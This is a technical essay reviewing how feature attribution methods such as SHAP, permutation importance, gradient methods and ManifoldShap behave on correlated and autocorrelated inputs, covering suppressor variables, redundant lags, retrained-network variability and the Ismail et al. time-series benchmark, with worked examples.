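Flexible models are less reliable. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 simulated observations, in which the target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In both kinds of model, the two correlated inputs ranked above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. The rankings were correct when the inputs were uncorrelated.

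To find the cause, they trained forests on 200 points with two correlated inputs, only the first of which affected the target. Where there were data, the predictions followed the first input alone. In the corners without data, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both, because each tree predicts an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on its splits. Permutation moves many points into those corners, which raises the second input's importance score. The forest does respond to the second input there, although the process that generated the data does not.

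*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in housing data. Its linear regression included products of pairs of inputs, which can grow very large when the two values would not normally occur together. The property-tax input had a SHAP score of 448 for one house with a predicted value of 6.0, on a scale where the average house is worth 22.5. One of the altered houses used to compute that score had a predicted value of −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, presumably because a forest averages training targets, so its predictions stay within their range.

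Their remedy is to predict each input from the others and shuffle only the residuals, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. For lag 1 of the AR(1) process, this brings the variance of the difference back to 0.2. The remedy also changes what the score measures. Shuffling lag 1 freely raises model A's mean squared error by 1.62, whereas shuffling only the part that lag 2 can't predict raises it by 0.31. The model uses lag 1 just as much in both cases, so the lower figure reflects how little information lag 1 adds to lag 2.

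### Three small models with a known answer

A July 2026 preprint, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, tests eleven attribution methods on models simple enough to check by hand. The window has two lags. In the noisy version of the data, the newer value depends on the older one plus fresh noise:

$$\text{lag 1} = \delta \times \text{lag 2} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 1).$$

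In the noise-free version, lag 1 is exactly δ × lag 2. The three models are

$$f_1 = \beta \times \text{lag 1}$$

$$f_2 = \beta \times \text{lag 1} + \gamma \times \text{lag 2}$$

$$f_3 = \beta \times \text{lag 1} + \gamma\,(\text{lag 1} - \delta \times \text{lag 2}).$$

The noisy data are used to compare f₁ with f₂, and the noise-free data to compare f₁ with f₃. Without noise, the bracket in f₃ is always zero, so f₁ and f₃ give the same forecast for every real window, but they differ on other windows. For example, suppose β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5, with lag 2 equal to 2 and lag 1 equal to 1. Both models output 1. If only lag 2 changes, to 0, f₁ still outputs 1 but f₃ outputs 1.5.

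The preprint sets two conditions for an attribution method:

- **On-manifold evaluation.** Scores may depend only on how the model behaves on windows that the data can produce (the "manifold"). Two models that agree on all such windows must get the same scores.
- **Conditional separation.** An input must score zero if it is independent of the model's output once all the other inputs are known.

Under these conditions, lag 2 should score zero for f₁ and f₃ and above zero for f₂.

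Both conditions come from a broader criterion, DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. The preprint's graph for a model has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two are still dependent when all the other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its graph implies the same conditional independences as the model's. To get a graph from ordinary scores, one averages each input's score over the data and draws an arrow wherever the average exceeds a threshold.

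These are the average scores for lag 2, with a cross where the preprint counts the result as wrong:

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 ✗ |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 ✗ |
| ShapTime | 1.27 ✗ | 1.60 | 1.80 ✗ |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 ✗ | 0.40 | 0.20 ✗ |
| Saliency (absolute gradient) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 ✗ |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 ✗ |
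| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 ✗ |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 ✗ |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 ✗ | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 ✗ | 0.00 |

According to the preprint's abstract, existing methods confuse direct and indirect influence under autocorrelation. The f₁ column tests this claim, because lag 2 is related to f₁'s output only through lag 1. Of the first eight methods, six score exactly 0.00 in that column and TS-MULE scores 0.01. Only ShapTime, which scores 1.27, is clearly wrong. Changing lag 2 alone can't produce that score, because it doesn't affect f₁.

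The autocorrelation in the test was also mild. Saliency is the size of the derivative, so if the constants were the same throughout, its scores of 0.50 and 0.25 imply that γ and δ were both 0.5 in size. The integrated-gradients score of 0.40 is then consistent with lag 2 having a variance of 1 and an average distance from its mean of 0.80. With those values, the correlation between the two lags in the noisy data is only 0.45.

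FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which replace a removed value with one that fits the rest of the series, make the opposite error. All three score zero for f₁ and f₃, but for f₂, which depends on lag 2 with a coefficient of about 0.5, FIT and WinIT also score zero and Dynamask scores only 0.01. The preprint counts Dynamask's 0.01 as a detection and TS-MULE's 0.01 as a false alarm, which is consistent if any nonzero score counts as an arrow. With a threshold of 0.05, Dynamask's score would be a miss and TS-MULE's would be a correct negative.

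The preprint still calls these three methods the most promising, on the grounds that their structure suits the two conditions. But the conditions only specify when a score must be zero or when two models must get equal scores, so a method that always returns zero satisfies both. Since the study gives no scores for lag 1, it doesn't show whether FIT and WinIT responded to anything in these models. For a grid engineer who wants to know which missing readings would spoil a forecast, overlooking a lag the model uses could be worse than a false alarm.

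### Problems in the argument

The preprint's main theorem is that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general. According to the proof sketch, which uses a model like f₁ on noisy data, both kinds of Shapley value credit lag 2 because autocorrelation shifts the expected output. This is true of conditional values, which give lag 2 half of βδ times its distance from the mean, but not of interventional values. The linear formula for interventional values gives lag 2 a score of zero when its coefficient is zero, as it is in f₁. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 matches the formula.

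The theorem can still hold, because one counterexample is enough to prove it. Conditional values fail on f₁, and interventional values fail on f₃ if one accepts on-manifold evaluation. But the two failures have different causes, and autocorrelation in noisy data explains only the failure on f₁.

A longer proof in the appendix has a similar gap. It uses a measure of how far the expected output moves, on average, when only lag 2 is known. This measure is proportional to |βδ| for f₁ and to |βδ + γ| for f₂, so it is the same for both models when γ = −2βδ. The algebra is correct, but the preprint extends the result to SHAP without showing that SHAP scores behave this way. In a linear model, interventional SHAP values always distinguish f₁ from f₂, because lag 2's coefficient is zero in f₁ and γ in f₂.

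The definition of the graph has a more serious flaw, which appears when one lag fully determines the other. In the noise-free data, lag 1 is δ × lag 2. Testing whether lag 2 gets an arrow means holding lag 1 fixed, which also fixes the output of f₁, so lag 2 gets no arrow, as the preprint concludes. Testing lag 1 means holding lag 2 fixed, which fixes lag 1 and therefore the output, so lag 1 gets no arrow either. The definition therefore gives an empty graph, although f₁ uses lag 1 and the preprint draws an arrow from lag 1 to the forecast.

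Every model gets an empty graph on these data. Conditional separation then requires both lags to score zero, so a method can pass by returning only zeros but fails if it gives lag 1 full credit for f₁. Shapley values cannot pass, because they must add up to the difference between the output and the average output.

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data already know this problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain in which X determines Y exactly and Y influences Z. A standard algorithm based on conditional-independence tests correctly removes the link between X and Z, but also removes the real link between Y and Z. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists neighbouring points on a climate grid and sets of lags from a deterministic system as places where near-deterministic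 relations are expected. In an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99, only 2% of lag 1's variance remains once lag 2 is known, so a test of whether lag 1 directly affects the current value has little variation to use.

Noise doesn't fix the definition when a model forecasts several steps ahead. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 × lag 1 for the next hour and 0.81 × lag 1 for the hour after. For each forecast, the definition holds the other forecast fixed along with the other inputs. Lag 1 can be calculated exactly from either forecast, so the definition draws no arrow from lag 1 to either one, although lag 1 is the only input the model uses.

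The preprint proposes replacing ordinary scores with a transition tensor, an array with one entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and lag. With D variables and T lags, it has D × D × T entries, and forecasts over several steps need one array per step. The method averages each entry over the data and draws an arrow from source to target wherever the average is far enough from zero. This could help with several variables, where a single score per input can't show which variable's forecast the input affects. With one series and a one-step forecast, as in all three test models, the tensor is a list of T scores, the same format as an ordinary attribution.

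A signed score such as β(x − μ) averages to zero over the data, so averaging would erase every arrow unless one takes absolute values first. The preprint gives no rule for filling the array that meets both conditions, and calls finding one the central open problem.

### Does f₃ use lag 2?

Eight of the eleven methods give lag 2 a nonzero score for f₃, and the preprint counts all eight as wrong. The argument for this is that f₁ and f₃ make the same forecast for every window the data can produce. They therefore fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces may depend on accidents such as a network's random starting weights. A score that depends on such an accident has no bearing on any forecast the model will make.

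Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, take the same position with a similar model. Their loan predictor depends on whether the applicant is over 50, plus a hidden term that depends on life stage and applies only when life stage contradicts age. No real applicant has such a contradiction, but 31.8% of the feature subsets that KernelSHAP evaluated contained one. As the researchers enlarged the hidden term, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age for more and more applicants. They call the credit given to life stage spurious, and their own method avoids it by allowing only combinations that satisfy the database's rules. That works for age and life stage because an exact rule links them, which is not true of the lags of a noisy series.

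The opposing view is that the score is correct because f₃ does read lag 2. Rozenfeld holds that interventional values are sound in principle and that extrapolation is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly. Sarpong and Commey call the interventional value the natural quantity for debugging. The altered window may also occur in practice, for example when a meter freezes or the software fills a gap with a zero. f₃'s forecast will then change, while f₁'s may not.

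With on-manifold evaluation, no method that meets the condition can show which of the two lags a model uses, and this is hard to accept. For example, a model that outputs βδ × lag 2 and ignores lag 1 agrees with f₁ everywhere on noise-free data. The condition therefore requires the two models to get the same scores, although they share no inputs.

The preprint's proposed check for real data leads to the same conclusion. If an explanation shows no arrow from an input, changing that input while holding the rest of the window fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. For f₃, changing lag 2 alters the forecast, so the answer the preprint marks as correct would fail the check. The preprint also defines the manifold by the data the model receives in use. If even one window in a thousand contains a frozen reading that breaks the rule, f₁ and f₃ no longer give the same forecast for every window,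 so the condition no longer requires equal scores.

The nonzero score is therefore correct as a sign that f₁ uses lag 2, but its size is harder to interpret. KernelSHAP's 0.20 comes entirely from altered windows, and an analyst should not read it as lag 2's contribution to ordinary forecasts, because f₁ would make the same forecasts without lag 2.

### Shapley values restricted to realistic windows

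On-manifold evaluation excludes very little when the noise is normally distributed, because every window is then possible and a permuted one is merely improbable. A practical version needs a cutoff. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose one called ManifoldShap. It draws missing inputs as interventional values do, then discards any combination that falls outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

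$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr].$$

The region Z might be the set of inputs where the estimated density of the data exceeds a threshold, chosen so that Z contains 99.9% of the data. In practice, the method only requires a classifier that detects whether an input lies in Z.

For the AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9, this gives a nonzero score to a lag the model doesn't use. Suppose the model outputs lag 1, both lags equal 1, and Z contains the windows whose lags differ by less than 1.34, which include 99.7% of real windows. When only lag 2 is known, the calculation draws lag 1 from its usual distribution but keeps only values between −0.34 and 2.34. These average 0.56, so knowing lag 2 moves the expected output from 0 to 0.56. Lag 2 scores half of that, 0.28, and lag 1 scores 0.72. By comparison, lag 2's interventional score is 0 and its conditional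 score is 0.45.

The unused input gets credit because, once unrealistic windows are discarded, its value gives information about lag 1. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused input scores zero if Z, the set of realistic windows, is a box, with separate limits on each input. Realistic windows of an autocorrelated series form a diagonal strip, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

The ManifoldShap experiments used two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns the first. Interventional values ranked the first input higher for every data point. ManifoldShap got the order wrong for 4% of points, and conditional values for more than 30%. A second test added five times the second input to the model's output, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional values ranked the second input higher for more than half of the points, compared with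 about 10% for ManifoldShap.

The restriction can also expose a model built to hide which feature it uses. Taufiq and colleagues built a classifier for 6,172 criminal defendants that used only race on realistic inputs and switched to an invented feature, correlated with race, on unrealistic ones. Interventional and conditional values both ranked an invented feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap never ranked an invented feature first, and it ranked race first for most defendants. This is a good reason to use ManifoldShap when a developer may have tampered with a model, but finding out which lags an ordinary forecaster uses is a different problem.

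ManifoldShap loses its advantage as the correlation grows. Taufiq and colleagues found that at a correlation of 0.99 it behaves much like conditional values, because the region becomes very thin. In the AR(1) example with ρ = 0.99 and a strip drawn in the same way, the unused lag scores 0.47, compared with 0.495 for the conditional value. On the preprint's noise-free data, the region is a line that random draws never hit, so the value is undefined. Widening the line slightly gives f₁ and f₃ nearly the same scores, as on-manifold evaluation requires, but each lag gets about half the credit in both models, even though f₁ does not use lag 2.

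## Redundant lags, unstable scores and lags that only cancel noise

The models f₁ and f₃ make identical forecasts on noise-free data because one lag determines the other exactly. Real series contain noise, so neighbouring lags are never exact copies, but they can be similar enough for differently built models to forecast about equally well. An attribution that is faithful to one trained model may therefore not hold for another model trained on the same data.

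### How little one lag adds to its neighbours

In an AR(1) process with variance 1, the best estimate of a value from the values on either side of it is

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(y_{t-1} + y_{t+1}),$$

and this estimate leaves a variance of (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, each neighbour gets a weight of 0.497 and the remaining variance is 0.19/1.81 = 0.105, so two neighbours recover about 89.5% of the variance of the value between them. Values further away add nothing once both neighbours are known. Lag 1 and the oldest lag have only one neighbour in the window, which recovers 81%.

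This redundancy makes a regression's coefficients hard to pin down. For two adjacent lags with variance 1, n windows and noise of variance σ², the variance of each estimated coefficient is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\beta}_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The second factor is the variance inflation factor. It is 1 for uncorrelated inputs and about 5.3 for ρ = 0.9, which makes the standard error 2.3 times as large. For a lag with neighbours on both sides, the factor is 1/0.105, or 9.5.

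Suppose two analysts each fit such a regression to 100 windows of the AR(1) series. The true coefficients are 0.9 and 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The two errors have a correlation of −0.9, so when one coefficient comes out too low the other usually comes out too high. These two results would be unremarkable:

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
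| First fit | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.192 |
| Second fit | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.192 |

The best possible error is 0.190. When every value in the window is 1, the interventional Shapley values equal the coefficients, so lag 2 raises the forecast in one model and lowers it in the other. Both attributions are faithful to their models. The sums of the coefficients, 0.89 and 0.91, differ far less than the lag 2 coefficients do, which is the idea behind scoring lags in groups.

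### Models that share no inputs

Strong autocorrelation doesn't always make lags interchangeable. When forecasting one step ahead, model B, which reads only lag 2, has 1.81 times the error of model A. Raising ρ doesn't bring model B closer to the best forecast in relative error, because the best forecast improves too. The ratio of the two errors is 1 + ρ², which approaches 2 as ρ approaches 1.

The further ahead a model forecasts, the less its accuracy depends on which lag it uses. Twelve steps ahead, the best forecast from lag 1 is 0.28 × lag 1, with an error of 0.920. The best forecast from lag 2 alone is 0.25 × lag 2, with an error of 0.935, which is less than 2% higher even though the two forecasts share no input. An analyst who trained several networks for this task could easily get some that use lag 1, some that use lag 2, and many that use a mixture of both.

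Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for many models explaining the same data about equally well. According to *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), earlier studies found that such models differ in their attributions, and one found that forecasting models in particular vary in how they rely on inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the similarity of attribution maps as separate from accuracy. In its experiments, the accuracy of an image classifier retrained on the CIFAR-10 data set with different random choices had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, which doesn't guarantee that the networks use the same pixels.

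### What happened when Krell and colleagues raised the correlation

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured how much attributions vary across retrained networks. Their inputs are synthetic maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, drawn from a normal distribution whose correlations come from real monthly data. The target is the sum of one piecewise-linear function per cell, each depending only on that cell's value, so a cell's true contribution is the value of its function.

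To raise the correlation, Krell and colleagues repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, giving the ones more weight each time. By their formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real data have a correlation of 0.10 at the first of nine levels, 0.85 at the fifth, 0.94 at the sixth and more than 0.999 at the ninth. At each level they used four training sets of 1,000 to 1 million maps. They trained ten fully connected networks on each set, differing only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks. They then explained 100 validation maps with each network, using SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input, and correlated every attribution map with the true contributions and with the maps from the other networks.

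With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement between the attributions and the true contributions did not fall as the correlation rose. It improved at first, perhaps because smoother maps are easier to learn from. But the agreement became much more variable, and this variation increased sharply at the sixth correlation level. Some attributions then matched the truth closely and others poorly, depending on the network and the map. With a million training maps, the networks learned nearly the right function at every level, and the attributions agreed closely with the truth and with each other.

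An attribution can miss the true contributions because the method misrepresents the network, or because the network learned a different function. Krell and colleagues mostly blame the networks. They ran two tests that replace cells and compare the change in output with the scores. The results did not get clearly worse as the correlation rose. This is useful evidence, although one test sets 50 cells at a time to zero, which creates very unnatural maps when all cells are strongly correlated.

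They also compared two ways of scoring square blocks of cells. Adding up the SHAP scores of the single cells gave almost the same results as treating each block as one input, and they take this as a sign that correlation had not harmed the SHAP scores. But the match may only mean that the networks had learned something close to a sum of separate terms. When a function is exactly such a sum, a block's interventional score always equals the sum of its cells' scores, whatever the correlations.

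The block scores' agreement with the truth rose substantially when the blocks grew from one cell to two by two, and so did their agreement between networks. So the networks differed mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they used.

The correlation in this experiment is mainly spatial. The redundancy calculation depends only on how strongly the inputs correlate, so it applies equally to neighbouring cells and neighbouring hours. A fully connected network also has no built-in information about the layout of its inputs. The main finding should therefore carry over to such a network with a window of lags, but its size may not:

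- Mixing in a matrix of ones raises the correlation between distant cells as well as close ones, whereas the correlation in an AR(1) series fades with distance.
- The maps are independent draws, but windows cut from one series overlap, so a million windows contain much less information than a million maps.
- The target is an exact function of the inputs. The next value of a real series always contains some noise.

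When windows overlap and the target is noisy, forecasters will probably need far more data before retrained networks agree. Recurrent networks could behave differently because they reuse the same weights at every time step. Krell and colleagues caution that their results may depend on the additive target and the type of network.

They suggest training several networks and comparing their attributions, a check that doesn't require knowing the true attributions. In their data, the maps on which the networks agreed most were also the closest to the truth. A forecaster can do this easily, and a lag whose score changes sign between runs should not support any conclusion about the series. But agreement cannot reveal an error that the attribution method makes every time. Conditional Shapley values, for instance, would give every network that reads only lag 1 the same fading curve.

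### A lag that only cancels noise

The second fit above gave lag 2 a small negative weight purely because of estimation error. But a large negative weight can be optimal, even for a lag that has no correlation with the target. Such an input is called a suppressor, and the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

Suppose a sensor's readings contain a slowly drifting error, and a signal appears only at the newest time step. The value before it contains drift alone. A model has to estimate the signal s from

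$$\text{lag 1} = s + n_1, \qquad \text{lag 2} = n_2.$$

The signal and the noise each have variance 1, the signal is independent of the noise, and n₁ and n₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Lag 1 then has variance 2, lag 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Only lag 1 has any covariance with the signal, namely 1. The best linear weights solve

$$2w_1 + 0.9w_2 = 1, \qquad 0.9w_1 + w_2 = 0,$$

which gives w₁ = 1/1.19 = 0.84 and w₂ = −0.9/1.19 = −0.76. The estimate is therefore 0.84 × (lag 1 − 0.9 × lag 2). The subtraction removes the part of the noise that lag 2 can predict and leaves the signal plus fresh noise of variance 0.19.

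Lag 2 is useless alone because the best prediction from it is always zero, which gives a mean squared error of 1. The error is 0.50 with lag 1 alone and 0.16 with both lags. Lag 2 is uncorrelated with the signal, but its partial correlation given lag 1 is −0.83. This is the reverse of the AR(1) forecasting example, where lag 2 was informative only without lag 1.

If the noise were identical at both steps, the weights would be 1 and −1 and the model would recover the signal exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this case to show why weights make poor importance scores. The two inputs appear equally important, although one contains only noise.

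*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give in a similar problem, where the signal is +1 or −1. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the input that carries the signal and s₂ in the suppressor, with correlation c between them, the suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the other input's weight. This factor is −0.9 in the sensor example. The suppressor's weight can be larger in magnitude if its noise is small enough, but not in this two-lag setting when the noise is stationary, because s₁ and s₂ are then equal.

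The suppressor received a nonzero score from gradients, integrated gradients, permutation, interventional and conditional Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. In the sensor example, permuting lag 2 raises the error from 0.16 to 1.30, which is worse than always guessing zero.

The suppressor scored exactly zero under several methods that account for correlations in the data. Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, while M-plots and FIRM use how the average output changes with the input's value. In the sensor example, the covariance between lag 2 and the output is 0.84 × 0.9 − 0.76 = 0, because the model removes exactly the part of the noise that lag 2 predicts.

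### Should a suppressor get any credit?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that it should not. They propose the statistical association property, under which an input can have a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. In their view, people already assume this when they use attributions to check a model, learn about the world or choose what to intervene on. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of disease.

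The same problem arises in audits. A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from another input. *Feature salience* adds that attributions alone cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut (an association in the training data that does not hold elsewhere).

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" an input when its output is independent of that input. The sensor example is a case of this if all the quantities are normally distributed. If an outside force raises the drift at lag 2 by 1, the drift at lag 1 rises by 0.9 and the estimate doesn't change. But if only the stored value of lag 2 is wrong by 1, the estimate changes by 0.76. If the value at lag 2 is missing and the software replaces it with zero, the mean squared error rises to 0.73, compared with 0.50 for a model that never used lag 2. Anyone who maintains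 the sensor needs to know that a wrong or missing value at lag 2 affects the estimate, which a score of zero would hide.

A faithful attribution must therefore report the suppressor, since the model's output depends on it. Statisticians had proposed versions of this requirement before the current debate. In *Variable importance in regression models*, Grömping (2015) lists two criteria for dividing up a regression's explained variance: an input should get a zero share if its coefficient is zero ("exclusion") and a nonzero share otherwise ("inclusion"). Multiplying each standardised coefficient by the input's correlation with the target violates inclusion, because it gives the suppressor a zero share. Chen and colleagues likewise consider being true to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

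Requiring each input to be associated with the target on its own also excludes inputs that matter only in combination. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives an example with two random bits, where the target is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The two bits together determine the target, although neither is associated with it on its own. In *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark for importance scores, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) also count inputs as important if they are tied to the target by construction, but still exclude pure suppressors.

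Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one input at a time is not enough, although their illustration, a product of two binary inputs, doesn't prove it, because learning that one input is 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5. They propose using causal knowledge instead. In their main example, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is then typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 grams and a diabetic who ate none. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it explains the reading, so ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrates lowering the risk of diabetes.

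Their method treats the other inputs as if someone had set them from outside. A glucose value set this way gives no information about the patient, so breakfast no longer changes the estimated risk and scores zero. Lag 2 also scores zero in the sensor example. However, the method requires a causal graph, and its definition includes the target but no trained model. Its scores therefore measure how the inputs relate to the target, and cannot show whether a particular forecaster uses lag 2.

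The methods that reject suppressors also have a cost in time series, which becomes clear when one applies them to model A. This table gives the score for lag 2, with both lags equal to 1 for the Shapley values:

| | Model A, which ignores lag 2 | Sensor model, which uses lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | −0.756 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.405 | −0.208 |
| Pattern | 0.81 | 0 |
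| Correlation of lag 2 with the target | 0.81 | 0 |

Pattern gives the unused lag 0.81 and the used lag zero. This happens because, for the best linear model, an input's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target, so for a standardised series Pattern returns the autocorrelation function. The statistical association property allows these scores because it restricts only inputs that are unrelated to the target. Conditional values fail by both standards because they credit an unused lag and a suppressor.

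Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to find all the inputs a model uses, for example to remove the others, and that no single explanation serves every purpose. Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they are meant to measure the same notion of relevance. If the goal is to find which lags a model uses, the suppressor should get a nonzero score. But Haufe and colleagues are right that this score is not evidence that the lag predicts the target on its own, let alone causes it.

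An analyst can guard against that misreading by printing each lag's own correlation with the target next to its score. A score of −0.76 beside a correlation of 0 suggests that the lag cancels noise. Real cases will be less clear because suppressors in practice are seldom completely uncorrelated with the target, as Wilming and colleagues note. A lag can also have a negative weight and a strong positive correlation. If each value in a series is 1.4 times lag 1 minus 0.5 times lag 2 plus noise, lag 2 has a correlation of 0.81 with the next value, but a faithful attribution will still show that a higher value at lag 2 lowers the forecast.

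## The synthetic benchmark of Ismail and colleagues

Krell and colleagues wrote the target function themselves, so they could measure how far an attribution was from the truth. A much-copied test for time series uses the same idea. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) hid a signal at known places in artificial series, trained neural networks to detect it, and checked whether attribution methods pointed to those places.

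### Seventy data sets with a planted signal

The network classifies each sample, a window of 50 variables over 50 time steps (2,500 cells), as positive or negative. Ismail and colleagues drew each variable's background series independently of the others. In most layouts, they then added 1 to certain cells in positive samples and subtracted 1 in negative ones, so only those cells are informative.

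The informative cells come in ten layouts:

| Layout | Where the informative cells are | Versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle Box | a block in the middle of the window | normal, small |
| Moving Box | a block whose position changes between samples | normal, small |
| Rare Time | most variables, for a short time | fixed, moving |
| Rare Feature | a few variables, for most of the time | fixed, moving |
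| Positional | a time, or a group of variables, specific to each class | time, variable |

More than 35% of the cells are informative in the normal boxes, fewer than 10% in the small boxes and fewer than 5% in the rare layouts. In the positional layouts, the network has to identify the class from the constant's position, because its value does not indicate the class.

The backgrounds come from seven processes. The simplest is white noise, which has no autocorrelation. The others are an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 and noise of variance 1, a "continuous" autoregressive process, a noisy sine wave, a wave of varying height and frequency, a nonlinear autoregressive process and a mixture of Gaussian processes. Combining the seven backgrounds with ten layouts gives 70 data sets. These may be less varied than they appear, because in the printed formula the continuous process differs from the AR(1)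 process only by an extra noise term with a weight of 0.001. Ismail and colleagues also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated one axis of each image as time.

They trained four kinds of network on these data:

- An **LSTM** is a recurrent network, which reads one time step at a time and carries a memory forward.
- An **LSTM with input-cell attention** can also look back at earlier inputs at every step.
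- A **temporal convolutional network (TCN)** slides filters along the time axis.
- A **transformer** weighs all the time steps against each other.

The main results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95%.

The researchers applied ten attribution methods to each network. Six rely on gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input) and two approximations of Shapley values. Three replace inputs: one singly, one in blocks and one by permutation. The last estimates Shapley values by sampling the orders in which inputs are added. As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method across the cells.

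### Scoring an attribution against the mask

Earlier tests usually removed a fixed number of top-ranked inputs and recorded how much the model's accuracy fell. Ismail and colleagues saw two faults in this. Saliency (the size of a score) falls roughly exponentially with rank, so the same number of inputs can account for most of one method's total saliency but little of another's. Removing inputs also produces windows unlike the training data, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Sara Hooker and colleagues had proposed retraining the network after each removal, but this takes a lot of computation.

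The benchmark's procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the cells by saliency.
2. Take cells from the top until they hold a chosen share d of the total saliency.
3. Replace them with values from the distribution that generated the background.
4. Measure the network's accuracy, and repeat for d = 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%.

Step 2 deals with the first fault, but Step 3 deals fully with the second only if the background is white noise. In an AR(1) background, a replacement value that doesn't fit the values on either side of it creates the same kind of jump as permutation. The paper specifies "the original distribution" without mentioning the neighbouring values.

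Accuracy alone is still hard to interpret, because it may stay high either when the method picked the wrong cells or when enough informative cells remain. Enough informative cells must often remain in the normal boxes. With a white-noise background, the sign of a single informative cell gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of the average of four gives it 97.7% of the time. A normal Middle Box has more than 875 such cells.

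Ismail and colleagues therefore also compare the selected cells with the mask, the map of informative cells. *Precision* measures how much of the selected saliency lies on informative cells, and *recall* measures how much of the informative cells' saliency the selection includes. With R for a cell's saliency,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{selected, informative}} R}{\sum_{\text{selected}} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{selected, informative}} R}{\sum_{\text{informative}} R}.$$

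Suppose a window has two informative cells, which score 0.5 and 0.1, and two noise cells, which score 0.3 and 0.1. At d = 80%, the selection contains the cells that score 0.5 and 0.3. Precision is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and recall is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

This version of recall doesn't penalise a method for completely overlooking an informative cell, because a cell with a score of zero adds nothing to either sum. If the second informative cell had scored zero, recall would have been 0.5/0.5 = 1, although the method had missed half of the signal.

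The paper summarises the curves for precision, recall and the two combined by the area under each. It also calculates these measures separately for time steps and variables. A variable counts as informative if it carries signal at any time step, and a time step counts as informative if any variable carries signal there.

### Right time steps, wrong variables

The methods located the informative time steps much better than the informative variables. Within an informative time step, they tended to give nearly every variable a high score, which produced very high recall but very low precision in the variable-only measures. In the Rare Time data, for example, the maps highlighted the correct short stretch but did not separate signal from noise within it. In Middle Box and Rare Feature, many combinations of network and method failed to find the informative cells at all.

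The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did, and Ismail and colleagues found no clear ranking of the methods. For the plain LSTM, masking the cells that a method ranked highest did not clearly reduce accuracy more than masking random cells. For the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply on every data set when the masked cells were those ranked highest by the gradient or SmoothGrad.

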